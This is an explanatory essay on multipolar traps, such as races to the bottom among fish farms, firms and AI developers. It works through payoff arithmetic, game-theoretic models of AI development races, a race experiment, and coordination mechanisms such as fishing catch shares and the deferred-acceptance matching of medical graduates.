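# Mechanisms for escaping multipolar traps: how to design them and which have worked

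## What a multipolar trap is and what a way out has to change

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party gains by sacrificing a value that all of them share, so they all sacrifice it and end up worse off. Fleets that fish a sea empty, countries that arm against one another and employers who undercut each other's wages can all fall into one. The parties need not be malicious or ignorant. Each may see an outcome that everyone would prefer but be unable to reach it alone. The word "multipolar" refers to the cause, which is that several parties decide independently and nobody above them can decide for all.

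A way out of a multipolar trap is a coordination mechanism, meaning a rule, institution or tool that changes incentives or information so that the parties can reach an outcome they all prefer. Some writers call these mechanisms "social technology", meaning rules and institutions that people design for a purpose and that others can test, copy and repair. Examples include secret ballots, fishing quotas and escrow accounts. The comparison with physical technology is limited because people, unlike machine parts, react to rules and look for ways around them.

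### Where the idea comes from

Scott Alexander's (2014) blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* popularized the term. The essay uses Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for whatever drives people into outcomes none of them wants. In Alexander's definition, competitors seek some X, such as profit, votes or military strength, and one of them finds that it can get more X if it will "throw some other value under the bus". Competitors that make this trade do well, and those that refuse fail. Once everyone has made it, their relative standing is about the same as before, but they are worse off in absolute terms. The process then repeats with another value.

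Alexander's clearest example is a lake where a thousand companies each run a fish farm that would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Waste from each farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so when all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter removes one farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If all the farms filter, each earns $700. Then one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. Others copy him, and by the time four hundred have switched off, Steve earns $600, less than when everybody filtered, while those who still filter earn $300. He proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and others start to copy him. Alexander observes that a self-interested owner has some reason to sign such a pact, but often a stronger reason to let the others sign and stay out.

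A stranger example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. The country fits Alexander's own definition rather poorly, because nobody there gets ahead by shocking themselves. A citizen would stop if everyone else did, unlike a fish farmer, who wants to pollute even when everyone else filters.

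Most of this is older than the essay. The reference article *Tragedy of the commons* traces it to the British economist William Forster Lloyd, who wrote in 1833 about unregulated grazing on common land. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the idea famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) and recommended one remedy, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His example was compulsory taxes, which people grumble about but accept because they see that voluntary taxes would reward anyone without a conscience.

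Three years before Hardin, the economist Mancur Olson asked in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups so often fail to act on a common interest. Each member of a large group enjoys the result whether or not he helps pay for it, and his own payment makes hardly any difference, so he keeps his money. Olson expected groups to act when they are small, can compel their members, or can offer something that only contributors get.

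Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with the brain injury that Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* then looked at why players still didn't wear helmets. The reasons included vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that a helmet would put its wearer at a disadvantage. One player said that going without was foolish, but that he did it because the other players did. If the league forced them to wear helmets, he said, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, declared that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate without helmets almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, so it is hard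 to explain their choice as a simple preference.

### Five firms

In a simple example, five firms each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. Restraint lowers a firm's own payoff by 3.5 and raises every firm's payoff, including its own, by 1. If k firms restrain themselves, each of them gets k − 3.5 and each racing firm gets k. Each firm therefore gets 1.5 if all five restrain themselves and 0 if all five race. A firm that restrains itself alone gets −2.5, and a firm that races alone gets 4.

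When j of the other four firms restrain, a firm that also restrains brings the number of restrainers to j + 1 and gets (j + 1) − 3.5, or j − 2.5. If it races instead, it gets j.

| Other firms restraining | Payoff if the firm restrains | Payoff if the firm races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |

In every row, a firm does better by 2.5 if it races, because a firm that restrains itself gives up 3.5 and gets only 1 back. Its restraint also creates 4 units for its rivals, but the firm's own payoff doesn't include them. For the five firms together, each act of restraint adds 1.5, which is the 5 gained less the 3.5 lost. Their total payoff is therefore 1.5k when k firms restrain themselves, and it reaches its maximum of 7.5 when all five do.

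All five firms racing is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. A firm that switched to restraint would drop from 0 to −2.5. All five restraining is not an equilibrium, because any one firm could go from 1.5 to 4 by racing. This is why *Moloch*, a forum entry on GreaterWrong, calls the trap a "bad Nash equilibrium", a term named after the mathematician John Nash. The firm that gets 4 is a free rider, because it benefits from the others' restraint without restraining itself.

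Schelling analysed this kind of game for any number of players and singled out the size of the smallest coalition whose members do better by restraining together than if nobody restrained. Here that size is four, because three restrainers get −0.5 each, which is worse than 0, while four get 0.5 each. The fifth firm collects 4 without restraining. The coalition's members are, in Schelling's phrase, "resentful of the free riders", but they are still better off than if nobody restrained. Each could gain 2.5 by leaving, though, so the coalition needs a way to keep its members in.

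The same arithmetic applies to the fish lake. If k farms filter, each of them earns k − 300 dollars and each polluter earns k dollars. A coalition is worthwhile once it includes 301 of the 1,000 farms, a much smaller share than the four in five needed among the firms.

### What a mechanism can change

The argument for racing relied on the payoffs in the table, on what the firm knew, and on the other firms' choices staying fixed whatever the firm chose. A mechanism can therefore change the payoffs, change what the parties know, or let each party make its choice depend on what the others choose.

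The most direct way out is to change the payoffs. A penalty above 2.5 for racing, or a reward above 2.5 for restraint, makes restraint the better choice whatever the others do. With a penalty of 3, a lone racer among four restrainers gets 1 instead of 4, which is less than the 1.5 it would get by restraining. Hardin's taxes and a league rule on helmets work this way. A merger does too, though less obviously. If four of the five firms merged, each division's restraint would take 3.5 from the new company's total payoff and add 4, so the company would restrain without any rule.

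Suppose instead that the firms can sign a contract under which each restrains only if all five do. A firm that signs along with the others gets 1.5. If it refuses, nobody restrains and it gets 0. Each firm therefore compares 1.5 with 0 instead of j − 2.5 with j. The payoffs in the table are unchanged, but a firm can no longer race while the others restrain, provided that the contract holds once everyone has signed it. Most of the difficulty lies in making it hold.

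Repetition can have a similar effect without a contract. If the firms meet again every year, four of them can show restraint as long as the fifth does, and race permanently once it stops. Racing then gains the fifth firm an extra 2.5 this year but loses it 1.5 in every later year. Whether the gain outweighs the losses depends on the firm's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period relative to the present one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the future losses are worth 13.5 today, so the firm does better by showing restraint. At 0.5, they are worth only 1.5, so it races.

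Information alone would not change what the five firms do in a single round. The gap is 2.5 in every row, so a firm that learned exactly what its rivals planned would still race. But penalties and conditional promises depend on information, because nobody can fine a racer they cannot identify, and no firm can match restraint it cannot see. Schelling observed that some choices, such as resigning in protest, are visible by nature, while others, such as getting vaccinated, leave a scar that people can show or hide. Someone who has refrained from fouling a public pond, he noted, may have no way to prove it. He added that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can monitor individual choices or only their total. In the shock country, information alone might be enough, because the citizens need only learn, all together, that none of them wants to enforce the rules.

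### How common such traps are

Alexander thought four things currently hold traps in check, but he expected technology to weaken all of them. Two are physical limits on what people can sacrifice (a slave worked to death earns his owner nothing) and spare resources, which leave room for art and friendship. The others are the fact that firms and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they value, and coordination through governments, guilds, religions and social codes. He didn't expect coordinating institutions to provide a way out, since the people inside them compete for jobs and status like everyone else. He also doubted that a well-run society could escape by isolating itself, since less scrupulous outsiders would overtake it. A central power strong enough to prevent every trap might become a tyranny. He hoped instead for a superintelligent AI that would look after human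 values. In *Studies On Slack*, a later essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, he acknowledged that some competition is necessary and that evolution produces its best results somewhere between total competition and none.

The blogger Artir answered the essay point by point on Nintil. He wrote that people in the shock country have families, so someone would say over dinner that the system is nonsense, the relatives would agree, and the agreement would spread to other households. He argued that most real dilemmas repeat and that reasonably clever people learn to cooperate in them. On the race to the bottom, in which competitors lower a standard step by step to undercut one another, he cited studies that had found none in air pollution or environmental certification, and one that had found some in employment protection. Rivals can also merge, as PayPal and X.com did in 2000 after months of 100-hour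 weeks spent trying to beat each other. He conceded a good deal to Alexander on education and the social sciences, and less on arms races.

Artir mainly claims that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and that assuming 95 per cent selfishness instead would be enough to change the outlook. As a rough check, suppose each of the five firms values a unit gained by a rival at a fraction w of a unit of its own. A firm that restrains itself loses 2.5 units net and its rivals gain 4, so it does so only if 4w is more than 2.5, which means w must be above 0.625. On the lake, an owner gives up $299 to bring the others $999 in total, so w must be at least about 0.3. A weight of 0.05 is far too low in both cases, though Artir offered no formula. His claim is more plausible if it means that a little concern for others may be enough to make people call a meeting, draft a rule and enforce it,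 even where it would never make them restrain themselves on their own.

Artir solves the lake problem in roughly this way. The owners sign a contract that binds only if all of them sign, and a court enforces it. Signing is worth $700, compared with nothing for not signing, and an owner who cheats afterwards pays a fine until he stops. Artir admits that a stubborn owner could demand payment for his signature, and he leaves that dispute to the court as well. The scheme works in theory, but only with a court that all the owners must obey, and Alexander never denied that enforced rules can end a trap. Countries in an arms race have no such court. For them, the reply on Nintil relies on looser evidence, such as shrinking nuclear stockpiles, countries that live happily without armies and a general wish to avoid war.

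The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave much stronger evidence against fatalism. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations, without control by a state agency or private owners, under rules that the users made and policed themselves. She drew a set of design principles from these cases. Hardin's later wording leaves room for them, since he wrote in the Econlib encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin. Ostrom's cases refute the claim that ruin is inevitable. They are weaker evidence that traps are rare or easy to leave, because she picked many of them for their long survival, and because the users were mostly neighbours who could watch one another and expected to go on meeting. In effect, they had good information and high discount factors, which rival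 companies and states often lack.

### A research programme

People who study the long-term future took up the problem almost at once, since a trap that nobody can leave could lock in a bad outcome for a very long time. A week after the essay appeared, Stuart Armstrong wrote in *Moloch* (2014) that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, might look into it under a more respectable name, and suggested "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". One of his readers pointed out that the economist Robert Frank had already described something very close, the "positional arms race", in which each competitor's spending cancels out the others'. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, treated the subject more formally in *Moloch's Toolbox* (2017), and Andrew Critch applied it to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Several 2026 posts under the same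 heading on GreaterWrong address the much narrower engineering problem of checking what a rival's computing hardware is doing.

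## Diagnosing the trap before choosing a mechanism

It is hard to tell from outside why five firms are all racing. They may race because racing is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, because each expects the others to race, because each hopes another will back down, or because only the first to finish earns much. The remedy depends on the reason. A fine can stop a firm that would race even if its rivals held back, but a firm that races only because it distrusts its rivals needs reassurance that they will hold back too.

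You can tell most cases apart by asking what a firm would do if it knew that all its rivals would restrain themselves, and what it would do if it knew that they would all race.

### Four games that look alike

In the example from the previous section, the answer is "race" both times, and the firm gains 2.5 by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Trust alone doesn't help here, so a mechanism has to change the payoffs or make each firm's restraint depend on the others'.

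The example becomes a different game if the benefit of restraint arises only when all five firms restrain themselves, perhaps because a single reckless firm can cause the accident that everyone fears. A firm that restrains itself then gets 1.5 if all the others do too and −3.5 otherwise, while a firm that races gets 0. Now a firm wants to race only if it expects some rival to race, so everyone restraining and everyone racing are both equilibria. This is an assurance game, as was the country of electric shocks. It is also called a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare.

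The firms in this version need only trust and information, not fines, but they need a lot of both. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if a firm thinks there is more than a 70 per cent chance that all four others will restrain themselves, the point at which 0.7 × 1.5 equals 0.3 × 3.5. If the firm judges each rival independently, it has to be about 91 per cent sure of each one. Promises are somewhat credible because a firm that plans to race gets 0 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a racing firm gains 1 for every rival it persuades to restrain itself.

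Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. To turn the original example into chicken, suppose that if all five firms race, an accident leaves each with −4. A firm whose rivals all race now prefers to restrain itself alone, because that leaves it with only −2.5. In the stable outcome, one firm restrains itself while the other four race and get 1 each, so every firm wants another to be the one that yields. They need a way to choose who yields. If they took turns, each would average 0.3 a round. The racers could also pay the firm that yields. Binding commitments can do harm here, because a firm that commits early to racing leaves the others to yield, and if all five commit to racing, the accident happens.

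In a race to be first, most of the reward goes to the winner. If the original payoffs also include a prize of 10 for the fastest firm, with equal chances for firms that move at the same speed, each of the five firms expects 3.5 when all restrain themselves. A lone racer gets 14, so a penalty must exceed 10.5 to deter it, compared with 2.5 without the prize. Threatening to race in later years also won't deter a firm if the contest is over by then. Sharing the prize works better, because if the firms agree in advance to split it equally, whoever wins, the gain from racing alone falls back to 2.5.

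| Game | If all the others restrain | If all the others race | What the parties need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Different payoffs, or restraint that depends on the others' restraint |
| Assurance game | Restrain | Race | Trust and information |
| Chicken | Race | Restrain | A way to choose who yields |
| Race to be first | Race, by a margin that grows with the prize | Race | A smaller or shared prize, and leads that rivals can close |

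### What to measure

Designers can rarely observe the payoffs of a real competition directly, so they have to infer them from things that are easier to observe, such as the number of parties and the value of winning. In the assurance version, with the payoffs unchanged, two firms need only 70 per cent confidence in each other, but ten firms need about 96 per cent confidence in each rival. The value of winning is the gap between coming first and coming second, so a large market that several firms can share may create less pressure than a small one that a single firm takes.

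How much a firm gains by breaking an agreement depends on how quickly rivals detect the breach and how long they then need to catch up. If they detect it in a week and need another month to catch up, the firm gains about five weeks. If they can never catch up, detecting the breach may not help them.

How much of the harm falls on the racers themselves also matters. The accident that lowered every firm's payoff by 4 turned a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. If the same accident hurt only bystanders, the firms' payoffs would not change, and they might have no reason to want a pact. Someone else would then have to make the harm affect the firms' payoffs.

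Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield gave a similar list for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They expected cooperation to be easier when developers trust one another, gain a lot from joint restraint, lose little by restraining themselves alone, gain little by defecting, and all suffer if everyone defects. The five-firm table has a number for each of these except trust: 1.5 for joint restraint, −2.5 for restraint alone, an extra 2.5 for defecting, and 0 when all race.

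In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Ali Dasdan (2025) gives five conditions for a coordination failure that resists ordinary solutions: there are several independent actors, their choices harm others, defection is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, the result is worse for everyone than joint restraint, and there are obstacles to enforcement. He concludes that AI development meets all five, but it is doubtful that racing is the best choice whatever rivals do. A diagnosis has to establish this, and in formal models of AI races, whether it holds depends on the model's parameters.

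### A race that teams settle in one move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

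A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of watching a rival succeed is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

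The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk in every row, and more information generally does too. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay in front. With five ignorant teams, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

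As an exception to the result on team numbers, extra teams reduce the risk when skill counts for a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in these conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The information in the model is about how capable the teams are, not whether they are keeping a promise. Each team also chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can respond to what a rival does. For these reasons, the result is not a case against monitoring.

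### A race in which rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had called for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. They asked whether firms that care only about profit would ever do this without a government. In their model, two firms can watch each other and change course at any time.

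Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the safety line. Above the line, a disaster can strike at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays level or rises as the leader's capability moves further above the line.

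In the model, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's capability, so two firms that advance together both earn more. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to hold back is the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The firms don't count losses to the rest of society. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if they did.

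The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, the firms move along the safety line when they are level. If one is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and let it do so.

In the simplest case, the hazard above the safety line is constant. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster than under joint pacing by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this, both firms find racing worth the risk. Either can secure the racing payoff by racing alone, so permanent pacing cannot hold. If a leader's rival will race regardless, slowing down lowers the leader's profit growth by (1 − g)α, because the leader slows and its rival doesn't. When the hazard is higher than that, the leader gains by slowing down anyway, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, racing and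 pacing are both equilibria. If the hazard rises with distance from the line, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the safety line would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

With the paper's figures of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two firms that start level on the safety line each get 0.40 from pacing and about 0.34 from racing, per unit of current profit, so both would rather pace. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would get by racing throughout. That loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing if it expects that its rival won't slow down too.

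The middle range is in effect an assurance game, in which the firms lack a reason to believe each other. At low hazard, the firms prefer to race, so they are not in a trap with each other. If the race endangers other people, better communication between the firms won't help those people. The remedy in that case is to make the firms bear more of the harm.

Fudenberg and Koh find that higher risk and faster safety progress favour pacing, as does patience if the hazard rises with distance. But if safety has fallen too far behind, the leader races for ever even under the pacing pattern, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave the danger in place until safety caught up.

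Their last result concerns hidden work, where a rival sees a firm's capability only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing builds a lead of L(1 − g) before anyone notices, and a rival that then races cannot close it. No pact to pace holds at low hazard, while at high hazard a pact holds whatever the lag. In between, it holds only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other figures as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 of the model's time units. At a hazard of 0.6 it is only 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison shows that firms need to see what their rivals are doing sooner when they fear a disaster less.

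Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know about their rivals, whereas in this model hidden capabilities increase the danger. The results differ because a team in the earlier model can use what it learns only to decide how many precautions to drop. In this model, a firm can use the information to respond to a breach, and the prospect of a response deters breaches. Openness about capabilities therefore helps most when the parties have agreed on what they will do with the information.

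The model has only two firms, and both know the hazard. In practice nobody knows it, and two firms with different estimates of it may believe they are in different games.

### What people do in an experimental race

Models show what follows from assumed payoffs, not how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

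In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

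The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants chose the unsafe move 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The researchers had registered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected less unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and they expected a participant's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play.

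The payoffs suggest one reason the risk level made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always stayed safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 each at the lowest risk level, 27 at the middle one and 7 at the highest. At the middle and highest levels, then, both players would do much better if both stayed safe. But a single unsafe move against a rival who always stayed safe would put a player half a step ahead, which was enough to win the whole prize. That player would run only a ninth of the maximum risk, and could expect about 99 units even in the 90 per cent group.

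The paper's title comes from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. In their fullest regression, a player in an average position who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of making an unsafe choice if the rival had just made one. When both players had just played safe, players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices and players who were behind tended to make more.

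Results like these can suggest what to test next, but they are a weak basis for choosing a mechanism. Researchers who test for many patterns will find some by chance. The link with race position is only just significant in the fullest regression (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the researchers leave out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In the type of regression they had planned in advance, the links with the rival's move and with race position both fall slightly short of significance. The researchers also didn't assign the rivals' moves at random, so the figures don't show that one player's unsafe move caused the other's. A follow-up could pair people with a computer that makes unsafe moves at random.

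The higher rate of unsafe play in the 10 per cent group also needs careful interpretation, because Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. In regressions that control for nationality, the difference between the risk levels is not significant. The experiment also left out the harm from AI that worries people most, which is harm to others, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

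### Whether talk of a race creates one

In an assurance game, a firm acts on what it expects others to do, so talk can change its behaviour. Suppose each of the five firms is 95 per cent sure that any given rival will restrain itself. The chance that all four rivals will do so is then 81 per cent, and restraint is the better choice. If constant talk of a race lowers confidence in each rival to 85 per cent, the chance falls to 52 per cent and all five firms race, which makes the talk self-fulfilling. In a prisoner's dilemma, the talk would make no difference because the firms would race anyway.

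Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, such as the incentive to cut corners. The Cold War "missile gap" is a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than forecast and that the United States was ahead.

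Some people who talk about a race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting a contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued against safety regulation in an essay that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has raised a different objection, more about payoffs than words. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, pointed out that people who fear someone will build a catastrophic machine can try to prevent such machines from being built, as well as trying to build a safer one first. One side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.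 Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, conceded that the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast, but held that going fast isn't clearly even in their selfish interest. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, she doubts that the hazard is low enough to make racing the only equilibrium. If she is right, the companies could be racing by mistake, and better information about the danger might slow them down.

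The reply is that the pressure is real, even if some people exaggerate it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves wrote that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy, as research groups compete for scarce talent and states announce plans for leadership in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity among the five worst risks, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual.

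Those are opinions, and widespread talk of a race may have influenced them. But the experts did not think the problem hopeless. When the survey asked them to assume pragmatic countermeasures, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and competitive dynamics was no longer one of them.

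## Changing the rules so that racing stops paying

Competitors race when speed wins them a larger share of something. A fine makes racing more expensive but leaves that reward in place. A different rule for dividing fish, jobs or financial trades can remove the reward, so that nobody has to hold back for the common good. Governments and professions have used such rules for decades in fisheries and in the hiring of young doctors, so there is a good deal of evidence about how they work.

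### Dividing the catch in advance

A common way to protect a fish stock is to limit the total catch and close the season once the fleet reaches the limit. But each tonne one boat lands then leaves less for the others. Suppose five boats share a limit of 100 tonnes, fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and each boat lands one tonne a day. The season lasts 20 days and each boat earns $20,000. A bigger engine costs $8,000 a season and doubles a boat's daily catch. If one boat buys it, that boat lands a third of the total and earns about $25,300 after paying for it, while the others drop to about $16,700 each. The others then do better by buying engines too, and even the last boat earns more with an engine ($12,000) than without one ($11,100). Once all five have engines, each still lands 20 tonnes, but the season lasts 10 days and each boat earns only $12,000.

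A catch share gives each boat's owner the right to land a fixed fraction of the catch limit at any time, here a fifth, or 20 tonnes. The engine still costs $8,000 but no longer brings in any extra fish. Owners also gain if the stock recovers, because each share would grow to 24 tonnes if the limit rose to 120. Shares that owners can sell are called individual transferable quotas.

Racing in real fisheries does other harm besides wasting engines. In *Slowing the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe gluts that push good fish into cheap frozen and canned products, and crews who take extra risks in an already dangerous job. They trace the idea of dividing the quota to the economist Francis Christy, who suggested it more than 40 years before their paper.

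*Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) pairs each of 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not adopt them at the time. It then compares how the fishing seasons in each pair changed, which removes the effect of anything that altered both seasons alike. On average, fishermen with catch shares took about one month longer to land 80 per cent of the year's catch.

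The season became shorter in a few fisheries, which tended to involve cheaper species caught by boats that also fished for more valuable ones. The researchers suspect that crews hurried through the cheaper fish to leave time for the rest. The sample leaves out some of the largest Alaskan fisheries, including pollock, because only annual catch figures were available. *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, a later paper by Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues on the same 39 fisheries, found mixed evidence on prices. Some species did much better than others. In British Columbia, for instance, wholesalers sold 94 per cent of their halibut fresh after individual quotas were introduced, up from 42 per cent.

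It is harder to show that catch shares also save fish. Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, assembled records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest recorded catch to date. By that measure, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries were collapsed in 2003. Fisheries with catch shares had about half the collapse rate of the others.

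Governments may have introduced catch shares where the fish were already doing well, and many of the 121 fisheries were in a few places, such as Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. Costello and colleagues therefore compared them with other fisheries matched by ecosystem, genus or species. Those with catch shares were still about 7 percentage points less likely to be in collapse, though they may have been healthier before catch shares began. The trend over time is better evidence. Each further year under catch shares was associated with a fall of between 0.37 and 0.54 percentage points in the probability of collapse, roughly enough to cancel the average yearly rise of 0.54 points elsewhere.

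Matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how well a government enforces its rules. Catches are also an imperfect guide to how many fish are left, since a fleet may land less when the regulator tightens the limit. All 121 fisheries with individual shares also had a scientifically set total limit, while many of the others may have had no effective limit. The study therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from dividing the catch. The evidence on season length is more direct.

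Neither result settles who gains. In the example, two boats could land all 100 tonnes in 50 days, so the other three owners might sell their shares and leave their boats in harbour. They would be paid for the shares, but their crews would get nothing. Birkenbach's *New evidence that catch shares slow the "race to fish"* reports the complaint that quota ends up with corporations at the expense of small operators. She notes that the Pacific groundfish programme includes safeguards against the kind of consolidation that occurred in New England.

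### Matching doctors to hospitals

American hospitals once raced to hire medical students. A hospital that made its offers before its rivals had more students to choose from, so the others made theirs earlier still. By 1944, the usual appointment date was two years before the job began (Roth 1991, *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*).

In 1945 the medical schools set a later common date, but this only moved the race to the hours after the offers went out. A student with an offer from her third choice wanted to wait in case her second choice had a place. The hospital wanted an answer at once, because the other people on its list were accepting jobs elsewhere. The organizers kept shortening the time for replies, and by 1949 had rejected even 12 hours as too long. Some students accepted one job and then left it for a better one.

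A central clearinghouse replaced this scramble in 1952. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but each then sent in a ranked list, which the clearinghouse used to match students to hospitals. Participation was voluntary, yet until the mid-1970s about 95 per cent of American medical graduates entered the match and accepted the job it gave them.

The standard method is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Suppose three students want posts at three hospitals, and each hospital has one post.

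| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | Cara | Ann | Ben |
| South | Cara | Ann | Ben |
| West | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| Ann | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | West | South |
| Cara | South | North | West |

In the first round, each hospital makes an offer to its first choice. Cara gets offers from North and South, holds South's and rejects North's. Ann holds West's offer without finally accepting it. In the second round, North makes an offer to Ann, who prefers it to West's and rejects West. In the third round, West offers Ben a place, and he holds it because he has no other offer. Every hospital's latest offer is now being held, so the offers become final. Cara goes to South, Ann to North and Ben to West.

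The result is stable, meaning that no hospital and student would both rather have each other than the match they got. West would prefer Ann, for example, but Ann prefers North, so no pair has a reason to make a private deal afterwards. Ann also loses nothing by holding an offer, because she can still take a better one in a later round. This solves the problem that the deadlines of the 1940s had made worse.

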